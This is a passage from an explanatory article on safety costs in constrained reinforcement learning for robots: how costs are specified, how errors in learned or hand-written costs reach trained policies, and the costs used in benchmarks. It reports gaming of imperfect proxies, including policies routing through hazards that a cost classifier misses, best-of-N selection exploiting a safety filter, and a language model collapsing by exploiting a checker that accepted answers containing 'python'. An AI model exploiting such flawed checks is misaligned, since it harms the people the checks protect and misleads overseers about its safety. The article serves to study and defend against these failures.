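# Where robot safety costs come from, and how their errors reach the trained robot

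## What a safety cost is and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The program that chooses the machine's actions, called the policy, observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures progress on the task. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which is above zero when a state or action counts as unsafe, and limits how much cost the policy may accumulate. Somebody has to supply the cost, and if the cost leaves out a danger, nothing in the training teaches the robot to avoid it.

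Suppose a robot arm clears a table while a person sits at it, and earns reward for each plate and glass it puts in a tray. The quickest route to the tray passes over the spot where the person rests a hand. Eventually, the arm swings a glass through that spot just as the person reaches for a cup. A useful safety cost has to be above zero at that moment or shortly before it.

### The constrained problem

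The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the most common framework for safe reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$: here, the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the dishes and the person. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, a command to the motors. A transition rule $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The arm collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and, separately, a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as one clearing of the table, is a trajectory, written $\tau$. Two totals then describe a policy:

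$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever comes later. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

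where $d$ is the budget, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. A designer can also use several costs, say one for striking the person and one for breaking glass, each with its own budget.

If costs are discounted with $\gamma=0.99$, a blow at step 200 counts for about 0.13 of a blow at the start, though it hurts just as much. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) avoids this by adding up the undiscounted cost over an episode of fixed length. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists two more variants, a limit on the average cost per step and a requirement that the total stay under a bound with at least a stated probability.

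### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

Alternatively, the designer can combine the reward and the cost into one number by picking a weight $w$, subtracting $w$ times the cost from the reward, and training as usual. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car can profit from driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

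Ray and colleagues argue more generally that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right weight before training starts. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may leave the robot unable to learn the task at all. They add that there is usually a level below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A designer can set that level as a budget but not as a weight. A separate cost may also carry over to new tasks, since a ban on striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

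Finding a weight that works by trial and error can take several training runs. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from outside robotics, in which a search for the weight that would make a neural network half as dense took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs one. Sometimes no weight works. Suppose the arm has only three ways of clearing the table, with the invented figures below, and the budget is 2.

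| Way of working | Reward | Cost | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.2 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross over the hand | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Go around the hand | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Wait until the hand has gone | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Going around is the best single choice within the budget, but no weight gives it the top score, because it beats waiting only for weights below 1 and beats crossing only for weights above 1.33. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a one-variable problem, where every weight leads to a solution that either violates the limit or goes further than the limit requires and performs much worse. They don't reject all penalties, and a fixed weight may work better for a soft preference, such as a mild dislike of jerky movement.

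### The training loop

Most practical algorithms keep the penalty but let its weight move. That moving weight is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and the quantity in play is the Lagrangian, $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Collect episodes.** Run the current policy and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. **Estimate.** Average the total reward and the total cost per episode to get $\hat J_R$ and $\hat J_C$.
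3. **Update the policy.** Change it slightly in the direction that raises $\hat J_R-\lambda \hat J_C$.
4. **Update the multiplier.** Set $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

So $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses the same loop with the last two steps swapped, and divides the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not cause wild jumps. Setting $\eta$ to zero freezes the multiplier and restores the fixed penalty.

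*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) states that if the loop settles, the expected cost is within the budget, and the multiplier is above zero only if that cost equals the budget. But the loop may not settle. Suppose the policy can choose among the three ways of working and switches at once to whichever scores best, with $\lambda$ starting at 0, a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.1. At first the arm crosses over the hand at a cost of 5, so $\lambda$ gains 0.3 per pass and reaches 1.5 after five passes. Waiting then scores best, so the cost drops to 0 and $\lambda$ loses 0.2 per pass. Two passes later, $\lambda$ is 1.1 and the arm is crossing again.

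Real policies change gradually, but they do swing like this. Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot in most of the simulated Safety Gym tasks. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it lags behind the behaviour it should correct. Their remedy adds two terms to the update, one for the size of the current excess and one for how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both earlier updates as special cases. None of these methods makes training safe, because the policy can exceed the budget while the multiplier is catching up.

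Because of this swinging, over many passes the arm in the example crosses about two times in five and waits the other three, for an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 6.4. That meets the budget and is better than going around. But anyone who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets an arm that always crosses or one that always waits. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that for some constrained problems no weighted sum of reward and cost can produce the best policy, so the ordinary loop fails there too. They give the policy the multiplier as part of the state and keep updating it while the robot works, so that the policy itself alternates. The person at the table might object to an arm that passes over their hand two times in five even though its average cost meets the budget, but that would be a problem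 with the budget rather than the algorithm.

In practice the loop cuts costs a great deal, but it also reduces reward. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to OpenAI's tasks, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared an unconstrained algorithm with its Lagrangian version on tasks that limit a simulated robot's speed. The Lagrangian version incurred 98% less cost and earned 45% less reward.

### What the numbers can mean

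A binary cost is either 0 or 1. In one of the tasks by Ji and colleagues, a finger joint of a robot hand can turn 20 degrees either way from the centre, and the cost is 1 whenever it turns more than 10. For the table-clearing arm, a binary cost might be 1 at every step in which the arm touches the person. The total is then a count of unsafe steps, which is easy to interpret, but a brush against a sleeve counts the same as a blow to the wrist. A graded cost grows with the severity of the event, for instance with the force of the contact, so the blow counts for more than the brush. It also determines how much more. If cost is proportional to force, one hard blow uses up as much of the budget as twenty touches a twentieth as strong, so the designer should make sure that this equivalence is intended.

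The budget needs the same scrutiny because it limits only the average cost per episode. With a binary cost, $d=0.1$ permits an average of one unsafe step in every ten episodes, but it also permits ten unsafe steps in a row in one episode out of every hundred. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, states that the multiplier constrains the average and not each step. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank safety requirements in three levels: constraints that hold at every step, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages. They put the budget on expected total cost in the weakest level.

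A budget of zero turns the limit on average cost into a strict rule. Because the cost is never negative, its expected total can be zero only if the policy practically never incurs any, so the discount stops mattering. The multiplier can also rise but never fall, since $\hat J_C-0$ is never negative. Gu and colleagues warn that a bound of zero may result in poor reward. It can still be the right choice for an arm beside a person, provided the cost marks only things that the arm can and should always avoid.

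### Harm done and harm no longer avoidable

A safety cost can mark the collision or the moments before it. In control engineering, the failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a glass touching a hand. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, given how it moves. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) defines the tube as the set of starting states from which every possible sequence of controls leads the system into the failure set at some time within the period considered. A state already in the failure set meets this definition immediately, so the tube contains the failure set.

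Suppose the arm moves towards a resting hand at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has no room to swerve. It needs 25 centimetres to stop, so every state with that speed and a smaller gap is in the tube, even though the arm hasn't touched anyone yet. If the arm carries a heavy jug that halves its braking, it needs 50 centimetres. The jug changes the tube without changing the failure set, because the tube depends on the dynamics, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) stresses. People also move, so *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) includes the states from which failure is inevitable under the worst disturbance, which at the table would be the person reaching straight into the arm's path.

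The choice between the tube and the failure set affects which policies are allowed only when the budget is positive. With a budget of zero, both allow the same policies, because a policy that never fails never enters the tube either. With a positive budget, suppose the arm makes 50 decisions per second and brakes too late from just inside the 25 centimetres. A binary cost on the tube is then 1 for about 25 steps before contact, while a binary cost on the failure set stays at 0 until contact.

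### Four ways to mark the same moment

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that designers who cannot write a good reward may also write a bad cost. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That still leaves a gap between the cost used in training and the true cost, which would mark exactly what the designers want avoided. In experiments, researchers usually treat the simulator's own cost as the true cost and withhold it from the learner to see how well a substitute does. A cost model is a substitute learned to estimate the true cost from states, images or trajectories. Some systems combine sources. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) keeps the simulator's cost and adds a danger score from a model trained on images and text to the multiplier update.

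When the arm carries the glass over the table as the person reaches for the cup, the cost can come from any of four sources. A hand-written rule takes the distance between gripper and hand from the simulator and returns 1 because it is under, say, 10 centimetres. A person who labels recordings watches the clip and marks those two seconds as unsafe. A classifier, trained on many such labels, takes the camera image and returns a danger score of 0.9, which the designers count as a cost because it exceeds their threshold. An algorithm can also infer the cost from demonstrations, without anyone labelling the moment. The people who showed the arm its task always carried glasses around the hand, though the way across was quicker, so the algorithm infers that the space above the hand carries a cost.

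## How an error in the cost becomes an error in behaviour

Each of the four sources supplies an estimate, $\hat c$, of the true cost $c$, and each estimate is wrong in some states. The harm from an error depends on how often the trained robot visits the states where it occurs, and accuracy on labelled data does not measure that frequency.

### The error along the robot's path

A policy's occupancy, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected number of steps per episode that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted as before. Multiplying the cost of each state and action by its occupancy and adding up gives the expected total cost, $J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The estimated total, $J_{\hat C}(\pi)$, is the same sum with $\hat c$ in place of $c$. Subtracting it gives

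$$J_C(\pi)-J_{\hat C}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big[c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big].$$

If costs are binary and undiscounted, the right-hand side is the number of unsafe steps per episode that the cost misses, minus the number of false alarms. Only mistakes about places the robot visits affect this difference, so a missed hazard on its usual route counts on every run. Missed hazards and false alarms cancel, so the estimated total can be correct even when the cost is wrong on individual steps.

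If the cost is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the steps that the policy takes, its total over an episode of $T$ steps is off by at most $\epsilon T$. A designer could lower the budget by that much to be safe, but with an average error of 0.05 over 100 steps, the margin is 5, which may be the whole budget.

Some robots train inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* proves the identity for that case, where the gap also includes the error in the predicted next state, weighted by its effect on the remaining cost. For 14 imagined steps, a discount of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 13.1 times the average cost error plus 83.2 times the average transition error. In experiments on StarCraft battles and simulated walking robots, the world model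 predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two main settings. In the StarCraft runs, most of the error came from imagined futures that were too safe, and the cost predictor itself was off by less than 1% of the real cost.

### A short route and a safe one

Suppose a wheeled robot carries trays from a dining room to the kitchen. The short route earns a reward of 10 but includes 20 unsafe steps across a strip where people push back their chairs. The safe route goes round the room in 100 steps, none unsafe, and earns 8. The cost budget is 5, with no discounting. If the robot must use a single route, training with the true cost settles on the safe one.

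Now a classifier supplies the cost. It labels 90% of the images from the strip as safe and gets all others right. The strip makes up 2% of the test data, so the classifier's accuracy is 98.2%, compared with 98% for one that never reported danger. The classifier flags only 2 of the 20 unsafe steps on the short route, so it puts that route's cost at 2. That is within the budget and the short route earns more reward, so the robot takes it and incurs a true cost of 20 on every trip.

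Suppose the classifier also raises false alarms on 10% of the safe route. The estimate for that route rises from 0 to 10, which is over the budget, so the cost now rules out the only route that endangers nobody. If the safe route supplies 5% of the test images, the classifier's accuracy falls only to 97.7%.

| Route | Reward | True cost | Estimate with missed hazards | Estimate with false alarms as well |
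|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With both kinds of error, no budget gives the right result. A budget below 2 rules out both routes, and a budget of at least 2 but below 10 allows only the short route. A budget of 10 or more allows both, and the robot takes the short one because its reward is higher.

The error rate on the robot's path, $e_\pi$, can therefore be far higher than the error rate on the test data, $e_D$. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a bound for learned safety filters that also applies here:

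$$e_\pi\le e_D+\sqrt{\chi^2\,e_D\,(1-e_D)}$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the policy and the test data spread their steps over the possible states, and is zero if they match. On the short route, the robot spends all its steps in a strip that supplies 2% of the test data. If its steps are spread over the strip in the same way as the test images, $\chi^2$ is $1/0.02-1=49$. With $e_D=0.018$, the bound is 0.95, and the actual error rate on the route is 0.9. Yet most studies judge cost models by prediction accuracy alone, as Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*.

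### Training moves the robot towards missed hazards

A policy picked at random would seldom encounter the classifier's worst errors. Training makes these encounters more likely because it favours any behaviour that earns reward without adding estimated cost, including taking a high-reward route through a hazard the classifier missed.

Wachi and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simple form of optimisation, which draws many candidates, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In their toy problem, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The predicted reward is noisier for the unsafe candidates, so most of the very highest scores belong to them. With one candidate, the result is unsafe in 2.3% of the cases in which anything passes. With 8,192 candidates and the same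 filter, it is unsafe in 99.96%. Picking at random among the candidates that pass keeps the rate near 2.3%. Making the filter more accurate may only delay this effect. For any share $\varepsilon$ of unsafe candidates that pass, drawing about $3/\varepsilon$ candidates can give a 95% chance of an unsafe result.

Whether this happens depends on the reward. In a test on language models, drawing more candidates raised the share of unsafe responses from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another. For robots, an increase is probably more typical, since designers need a safety cost mainly when the dangerous way to do a task is also the faster one. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy after every round, whereas the candidates in this test came from a fixed source. Wachi and colleagues suspect that these repeated changes amplify errors further, but they did not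 test this.

An imperfect substitute cost almost always leaves some room for exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem about rewards that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. The theorem also applies to costs, because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. If the robot can vary its action probabilities freely, any substitute cost either ranks all policies as the true cost does, treats them all as equal, or ranks some pair the wrong way round. Training won't necessarily end up at such a pair. If the robot can choose only from a limited list of policies, there is usually an imperfect substitute that reverses no pair. For errors in a world model, even a limited list gives no such assurance.

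One defence is to keep the policy close to a trusted base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) does this with the same $\chi^2$ distance, to limit how far the true reward can fall short when a policy trains on a faulty one. Policies that exploited a faulty reward usually did so in states the base policy hardly ever reached. In a traffic simulation, for instance, the exploiting policy stopped cars indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers almost never do.

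Designers can also test the cost on the steps that the trained policy takes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does this, using the highest cost in the rest of the episode to decide afterwards whether a step was safe. Its learned safety check passed a non-negligible fraction of the unsafe actions. (The paper calls these false positives, because "positive" there means safe.)

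### Missed hazards

Missed hazards do less damage if the misses are random. Suppose the classifier misses each unsafe step in the strip with 90% probability, wherever the robot is. The estimate for the short route then averages 2 however the robot drives, so the route exceeds a budget of 1. Suppose instead that the classifier always recognises two spots in the strip and never the other eighteen. The robot can learn to swerve around those two, which brings the estimate down to 0, so the route fits any budget.

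Most of the evidence on this difference comes from language models trained on the verdicts of automatic checkers, where accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a hazard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 such studies and concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study, a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed from 85.6% to 0.6% because its checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". A similar flaw that took effect only half the time did not cause a collapse, because exploiting it earned too little reward. Random errors can also cause a collapse, as happened to a different model when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. In robot tasks, *TraCeS* (2025)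 found that flipping up to 10% of safety labels had little effect and that flipping 20% raised the cost modestly.

For some missed hazards, no value of the multiplier $\lambda$ will make the policy choose the safe action. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives an example with a single decision and a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a true cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The unsafe event never occurred in the data, so the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy maximises $r-\lambda\hat c$, which is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, so it chooses the unsafe action whatever $\lambda$ is.

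Suppose the designers measure the real cost after each episode and use it to update the multiplier. The multiplier then grows by $\eta$ each time, so with $\eta=0.1$ it reaches 100 after a thousand episodes, and the robot still chooses the unsafe action. The same thing happens if the cost model gives both actions a cost of 1, because the penalty then cancels out of the comparison. If the designers had used the estimated cost of 0 instead, the multiplier would have stayed at zero and the training records would have shown no violations. Designers can at least treat a multiplier that grows without limit as a sign that something is wrong, though on a strict budget it may also mean that the task is impossible.

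### False alarms

False alarms make a robot take detours or stop. With a budget of zero, one false alarm on every useful route rules out the task. The multiplier can only rise under that budget, so training pushes the robot towards standing still. The mistake may also be hard to discover, because a robot that avoids a place collects no evidence that the place is harmless.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows how a cost error changes the behaviour of a planner that has to get past a forbidden disk. With exact distances to the disk, the planner reached its goal safely. When the distances contained random noise, or came from a network trained only on the near side of the disk, it stopped short in front of hazards that did not exist. With exact distances but a wrong model of its own speed, it planned a safe path and then clipped the disk. A gap in the training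 data does not always lead to caution, because the network might just as easily have underestimated the hazard on the far side and sent the planner through the disk.

Designers often accept false alarms to miss fewer hazards. In *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025), raising the penalty for missed hazards to 6.92 left no missed hazards in the training samples, but put more safe samples inside the forbidden region.

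### Wrong scale or offset

An estimated cost can rank every policy correctly and still be wrong in scale. If $\hat c$ is half of $c$ everywhere, a budget of 5 on the estimate allows a true cost of 10. Halving the budget to 2.5 restores the intended limit of 5.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, prove a more general version. Suppose the designers add a signal $u$, such as a danger score, to the true cost with a positive weight $b$, so that training uses $c+bu$. Suppose also that for every possible policy the mean of $u$ is affine in the mean true cost, which means $\mathbb E[u]=\alpha\,\mathbb E[c]+\beta$ with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ throughout. Then

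$$\mathbb E[c+bu]=(1+b\alpha)\,\mathbb E[c]+b\beta .$$

As long as $1+b\alpha$ is positive, this stays within the budget $d$ exactly when

$$\mathbb E[c]\le\frac{d-b\beta}{1+b\alpha}.$$

The added signal permits the same policies as the original cost with a different budget, so the designers could have achieved the same result by changing the budget alone. Tetteh and Fleming raise this as a possible failure of systems that average a danger score over a whole round of training before it reaches the multiplier, but they do not claim that any real score meets the condition.

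Random labelling errors do meet it if episodes have a fixed length. Let the cost miss a fraction $m$ of unsafe steps and raise false alarms on a fraction $f$ of safe ones, regardless of where the robot is. Its mean at a step is then $f+(1-m-f)\,c$, an equation that Gupta and Joshi give for noisy checkers. Over $T$ steps, a budget of $d$ on the estimate limits the true cost to

$$\frac{d-fT}{1-m-f}.$$

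With $m=0.9$ and $f=0$, the robot in the dining room behaves as if it had a perfect classifier and a budget of 50. Lowering the budget to 0.5 would restore the intended limit of 5. False alarms are harder to compensate for, because at a rate of 5% over 100 steps they use up the whole budget of 5 even if nothing dangerous happens. The checkers that Gupta and Joshi review cause less trouble here. The algorithms that use them compare answers to the same question with one another, so a constant offset cancels out, whereas a constrained algorithm compares its total with a fixed number, so the offset remains.

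Real errors of scale are rarely uniform. Li and colleagues point out that two costs can rank all trajectories identically and still have different averages. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 0, 0, 0 and 40, and a model that learned only their order gives them 0, 0, 0 and 8. The true average is 10 but the estimated average is 2, so a policy that exceeds a budget of 5 appears to meet it. In robotics, a few episodes often have very high costs, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is often in a position to hit the next.

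Measuring the real cost removes the effect of uniform errors in the estimate. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the multiplier follows the measured cost, and the policy update standardises the estimated cost differences between actions, so doubling every estimate changes neither. Adding a fixed constant to the estimated cost is less reliable. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports more violations with a constant of 5 than with a constant of 3.

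### Late signals

A cost may mark the right event, but only once the robot can no longer prevent it. For instance, a cost on contact is still zero when the table-clearing arm is already too close to a hand to stop. If the training data includes enough collisions, the robot can still learn to predict future cost and avoid the states that lead to it. With few collisions in the data, it may never learn that those states lead to contact.

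*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) maps the predicted future cost for a simulated car on a motorway. When the labels marked only the final unsafe moment, the predicted cost was close to zero everywhere else, even dangerously near other vehicles. Spreading the cost back over the moments leading up to the unsafe one reduced violations.

Careful data collection can make the problem worse. If people stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the recordings end in states that look safe but from which the robot would have crashed. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, recreated this by removing all unsafe data from recordings of 17 simulated tasks. Each of six existing methods produced a safe policy on at most three tasks. In their system, a language model writes a cautious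 cost that also marks states near the unsafe ones. The system then uses a learned model of the robot's motion to extend the recordings into unsafe states. When they added this system to a method that had produced no safe policies, it produced safe policies on 15 tasks. The average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, though some of the earlier reward probably came from unsafe behaviour.

### Missing kinds of harm

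A cost can be right about every collision and still leave out spills. If a robot arm pours hot tea near a person and only contact counts as unsafe, the cost misses every scald, and training gives the arm an incentive to pour as fast as it can. A larger test set won't reveal the problem if the people who labelled it used the same definition. The multiplier won't rise in response to spills either, because the measured cost leaves them out too. Someone has to watch the trained robot to notice the missing harm.

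Good behaviour doesn't prove that the cost detects danger. In a simulated driving task, Tetteh and Fleming gave the policy a reward bonus that depended on a vision-language model's score for each image. When they replaced the score with a constant, the policy had about as few serious failures as before.

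## Collision and boundary costs written by hand

A simulator tracks every object's position, speed and contacts. A programmer can use those values to write a safety cost in a few lines of code, without labels or a learned model. The code applies its rule exactly at every step, apart from occasional errors in the simulator's contact report, so most mistakes in the cost come from the rule itself.

### Turning "do not hit things" into code

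Many studies use the rules of Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in which a simulated robot crosses a floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Ray and colleagues put five kinds of things in its way: hazards (circles on the floor that the robot can drive through), vases (small blocks that stand for fragile objects), fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. The documentation of Safety-Gymnasium and the paper by Ji and colleagues give rules like these:

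| To be avoided | What the code reads | When the cost is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Distance from the robot to the hazard's centre | The distance is no larger than the hazard's size |
| Pillar | Contacts | The robot touches it |
| Vase | Contacts and the vase's movement | The robot touches or displaces it |
| Wrong button | Contacts and a timer | The robot touches it while the timer is at zero |
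| Boundary | The robot's position | The robot crosses from inside to outside |
| Speeding | Speed across the floor, $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$ | The speed exceeds the limit |

In simplified form, the code for hazards and pillars looks like this:

```
cost = 0
for hazard in hazards:
    distance = length(robot.position - hazard.centre)
    if distance <= hazard.size:
        cost += weight * (hazard.size - distance)
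for pillar in pillars:
    if touching(robot, pillar):
        cost += weight
```

Small choices in such code can matter a lot. After the robot presses the right button, all buttons disappear from its sensors for a short time. Touching one during that time adds no cost, which seems fair because the robot can't perceive them. The boundary rule is harder to get right. A robot that leaves once and stays outside for 500 steps incurs a total cost of 1 if the code adds 1 for each crossing, but 500 if it adds 1 for every step outside.

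The programmer also has to combine the rules. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of object and an overall cost, which can be the sum of the separate costs or a flag that is 1 if anything unsafe happened. Ray and colleagues used the flag in their experiments, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard gets the same cost as one that only hits the vase.

### What a graded hazard cost permits

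The hazard formula, weight × (size − distance to centre), gives a graded cost. If the size is 0.2 and the weight is 1, the cost per step rises from 0 at the edge to 0.2 at the centre. With a budget of 25, the robot can stay inside for this long:

| Position of the robot | Graded cost per step | Steps allowed, graded cost | Steps allowed, flat cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 inside the edge | 0.01 | 2,500 | 25 |
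| Halfway to the centre | 0.1 | 250 | 25 |
| At the centre | 0.2 | 125 | 25 |

An episode ends after 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend all of it in the hazard and stay within its budget of 25, as long as its average depth is at most 0.025. If it stays just inside the edge, it uses only 10. That might be fine if the circle includes a generous margin around the real danger, but not if the circle is the top of a staircase. Lowering the budget to 5 would limit the robot to 25 steps at the centre but would still allow 500 near the edge. A designer who doesn't want the robot to enter at all can add a fixed cost for being inside and keep the graded part, which helps the robot learn which way is out.

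Safety Gym turns its costs into 0 or 1 by default, so a budget of 25 can mean very different things in two experiments with identical hazards. Adding up these costs also doesn't show whether the unsafe steps were consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) illustrates this with two paths of similar total cost, one of which has a longer unbroken run of unsafe steps.

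### Why a budget of zero was hard to meet

A budget of zero removes these allowances, but training often fails to meet it. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested two algorithms in Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian uses the moving multiplier $\lambda$, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculates each policy update to respect the limit. The average cost settled at 0.5 with a budget of 0.5, but with a budget of zero, both algorithms still had violations after training had settled.

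He and colleagues blame costs that are always 0 or 1, because such a cost gives no signal until a violation has happened. That can't be the whole explanation, since their appendix defines only the pillar cost this way, while the hazard cost is graded. But both costs are zero everywhere outside the forbidden object, so a policy that occasionally grazes the edge gets little indication that it is too close.

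Tightening the budget didn't solve the problem. CPO reached zero violations with a budget of −1, but its reward fell sharply, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at zero. The next attempt was a cost for approaching danger:

$$c_t=\max(d_{t-1}-d_t,\,0),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest forbidden object. CPO quickly reached zero violations but again lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept a satisfactory reward. Without the maximum, neither algorithm reached zero. The costs then add up to $d_0-d_T$, the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so a robot can drive straight through a hazard at no total cost if it finishes as far from danger as it began.

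He and colleagues then automated the search. They added the output of a tiny neural network to the original cost. This network has 41 parameters and reads the robot's distance sensors. They started with 50 random networks, trained both algorithms with each one, kept the 10% with the fewest real violations, and altered those at random to produce the next 50. The search took about 54 hours. With the best network, both algorithms reached zero violations in the original task and in three others with different goals or obstacles. The network also worked for a wheeled robot, but on a four-legged robot only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO never learned the task.

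The network had learned to put a cost on the area next to each hazard, in effect surrounding the hazard with false alarms. Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to zero, so the robots kept straying into this outer band, but they stayed out of the hazard itself. They earned less reward than with the original cost. The largest hand-set margin that He and colleagues report also removed all violations, but with much less reward.

 

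Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that methods without a model of the robot's motion still often fail to reach near-zero violations or become too cautious. Their algorithm rebalances reward and cost at every update, so that each update achieves a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining room to improve reward.

### Hazards, feet and ceilings in CRAX

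*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds several of these tasks to run on graphics processors and adds new ones, such as walking under a low ceiling or with certain feet off the floor. Its cost for circular hazards is $w\max(0,\,1-d/r)$, where $d$ is the distance to the centre, $r$ the radius and $w$ a weight. Dividing by the radius makes the cost at the centre the same for hazards of any size, whereas under the Safety-Gymnasium formula a circle twice as wide costs twice as much at its centre. With a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.2, a robot 0.01 inside the edge incurs 0.05 per step, so a budget of 25 allows 500 steps there, compared with 2,500 under the Safety-Gymnasium formula. For walking robots that must avoid patches of ground, the cost grows with the square of the depth, so grazing a patch adds very little cost. The boundary cost applies at every step the robot spends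 outside the boundary.

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods and one unconstrained method on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget in 23 of the 24 combinations but had the highest reward among the safe policies in only 2. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy exceeds the budget, had the highest reward in 8 but exceeded the budget in 7. On two of the easiest tasks, even the unconstrained method stayed within the budget, so the cost did not restrict the policies there.

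The results were worse when the robots had to learn from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and still didn't reliably meet the budget. The simulator can use the exact distance to every hazard to compute the cost, but the policy still has to recognise the hazard in the image.

### Household rules for a vision-language-action model

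A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one with hand-written costs in simulated homes, where it had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Their code checks for five kinds of unsafe event:

- **Corners:** the robot collides where unreachable points heavily outnumber reachable ones nearby.
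- **Blind spots:** the robot hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- **Fragile collections:** the robot disturbs an object in a dense cluster of movable objects.
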